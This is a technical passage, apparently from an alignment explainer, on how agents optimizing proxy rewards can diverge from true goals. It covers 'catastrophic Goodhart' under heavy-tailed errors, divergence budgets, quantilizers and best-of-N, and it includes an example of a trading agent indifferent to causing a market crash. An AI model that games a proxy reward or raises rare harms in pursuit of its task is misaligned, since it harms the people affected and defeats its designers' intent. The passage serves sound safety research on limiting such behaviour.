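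The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. But people have spent a long time arranging their surroundings so that acceptable outcomes are easy to reach, so a proxy might need fewer bits. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead ask about the options it actually has, so that the designer wouldn't have to plan for all the others. The bound may therefore be much lower for agents that generalize well or keep asking questions, though none of this makes a low-information proxy safe.

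The other main result concerns limited optimizers. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy with at most that many bits and a positive β for which the tilted agent does better than the best uninformed policy. This result requires that the agent start from several equally good uninformed policies, and that these sometimes differ in true value once the environment is known.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Its covariance with true reward is positive on average, so the first small increase in β helps. The proof establishes only that some proxy and some β work, not how to find them or how large the improvement is. A given proxy can be harmful at every positive β, as is Wahi's second proxy, which overrates the most common output.

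Marklund's catastrophe and Aouad's harmless plateau come from different defaults, so they don't contradict each other. In Aouad's model, the default is as good on average as a random response, so an agent loses nothing by optimizing a useless proxy. In Marklund's, the default is much better than what an arbitrary goal would produce, and strong optimization removes that advantage. Real language models learn a good deal from human writing before anyone optimizes them against a reward model, so in this respect they seem closer to Marklund's case.

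### Heavy-tailed errors

A small divergence budget doesn't guarantee that the proxy stays informative. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, an agent can reach any average proxy score with arbitrarily little divergence, as in the earlier power-law example. If true utility has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average.

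If the error follows that power law and true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 0.02 nats that raise the average proxy score by about 2,000 can raise average true utility by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because true utility ends up about as high as it would be without any optimization.

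A tighter limit on the divergence reduces the true gain but still leaves the proxy score unlimited. Selecting harder doesn't help either. In this example, if the agent accepts only results with a proxy score above a high threshold t, their average true utility is only about 2/t above the default. The gain is 0.2 at t = 10, which takes 6.6 bits of selection, and 0.002 at t = 1,000, which takes 20 bits. Nearly every accepted result passes the threshold because of its error. If the error were normal with the same variance as true utility, 20 bits would raise true utility by about 3.5.

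Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for threshold selection. As the threshold rises, true utility returns to its default average if the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of true utility. True utility instead grows without limit if it is unbounded and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential. They also prove that a tilted agent's true utility grows without limit as β rises if error and true utility are independent and light-tailed and true utility is unbounded.

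The reassuring result assumes independence, a strong assumption that the errors of real reward models probably violate. The warning that a heavy-tailed proxy can reach any average with little divergence doesn't need that assumption, so it is more robust.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two real proxies, both reward models from language-model training. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but two models are too few to show what later ones will be like. Training also may not find the extreme policies, even where they exist.

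A designer can remove the problem by setting a low enough limit on the score any single result can get. Limiting the average score instead makes things worse. If the agent gains almost nothing from raising an already high average, it does best to reduce its divergence towards zero, and the true gain also falls towards zero.

### What budgets do to rare harms

An average can hide a large change in the probability of one event. Suppose a disaster has a default probability of one in a million. A budget of 1 nat of relative entropy lets an agent raise that probability to about 9.5%, because

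0.095 × ln(0.095/0.000001) + 0.905 × ln 0.905 ≈ 1.

The first term is large, but the agent pays it only 9.5% of the time. Under a different kind of budget, no outcome may become more than 2ᵇ times as likely as it was by default. The ratio q/p is then at most 2ᵇ everywhere, so the probability of any event also rises by at most that factor. The two kinds of budget give very different guarantees for the one-in-a-million disaster:

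| Budget (nats) | Highest probability if the budget limits average divergence | Highest probability if it limits ln(q/p) for every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 41% | 148 in a million |

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed agents of the second kind, called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announces the proposal and motivates it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options by its proxy, keeps the top fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the default distribution, and picks from that fraction at random in the default proportions. If a random trading strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with b = 10 has at most about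 a 1 in 1,000 chance, even if its proxy ranks every crash-causing strategy at the top.

A quantilizer is a threshold selector with a divergence of b bits. It has the highest expected proxy score of any agent that respects the cap, because it raises the best options to the maximum permitted ratio before using any others. No looser rule gives the same protection against harms that the designer can't identify in advance, because any outcome that an agent makes more than 2ᵇ times as likely might be the harmful one.

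This protection can reduce the gain in proxy score only slightly. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a 10-bit quantilizer gains 3.4 standard deviations, while an agent with an average budget of 10 bits could gain 3.7. In the worst case, however, the average budget would allow the one-in-a-million disaster to happen 55% of the time.

The protection weakens as the goal becomes more ambitious. A quantilizer needs 28.5 bits to gain 6 standard deviations. The cap on the ratio is then about 400 million, so it gives no protection against a one-in-a-million event. If the default rarely produces outcomes as good as we want, a quantilizer strong enough to find them can also find harms about as rare.

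Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it never makes an outcome more than N times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this method as a simple way to quantilize a language model's output. Best-of-100 has a divergence of at most 3.6 nats and can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 1 in 10,000. Without that guarantee, an agent with the same divergence could raise the risk to about 31%.

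If the proxy's highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, tilting at inverse temperature β never multiplies an outcome's probability by more than exp(βR). With an unbounded proxy, no positive β limits this factor.

These guarantees are all relative to the default. If the default already carries a 1% risk of disaster, a 10-bit cap allows the agent to make the disaster certain. The guarantees also apply to one decision at a time. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with an independent default probability of 1 in 1,000. The disaster's default probability is then one in a billion, and a 10-bit cap on the whole sequence would keep its probability below about one in a million. If the cap applies to each action separately, the agent can take all three with certainty.
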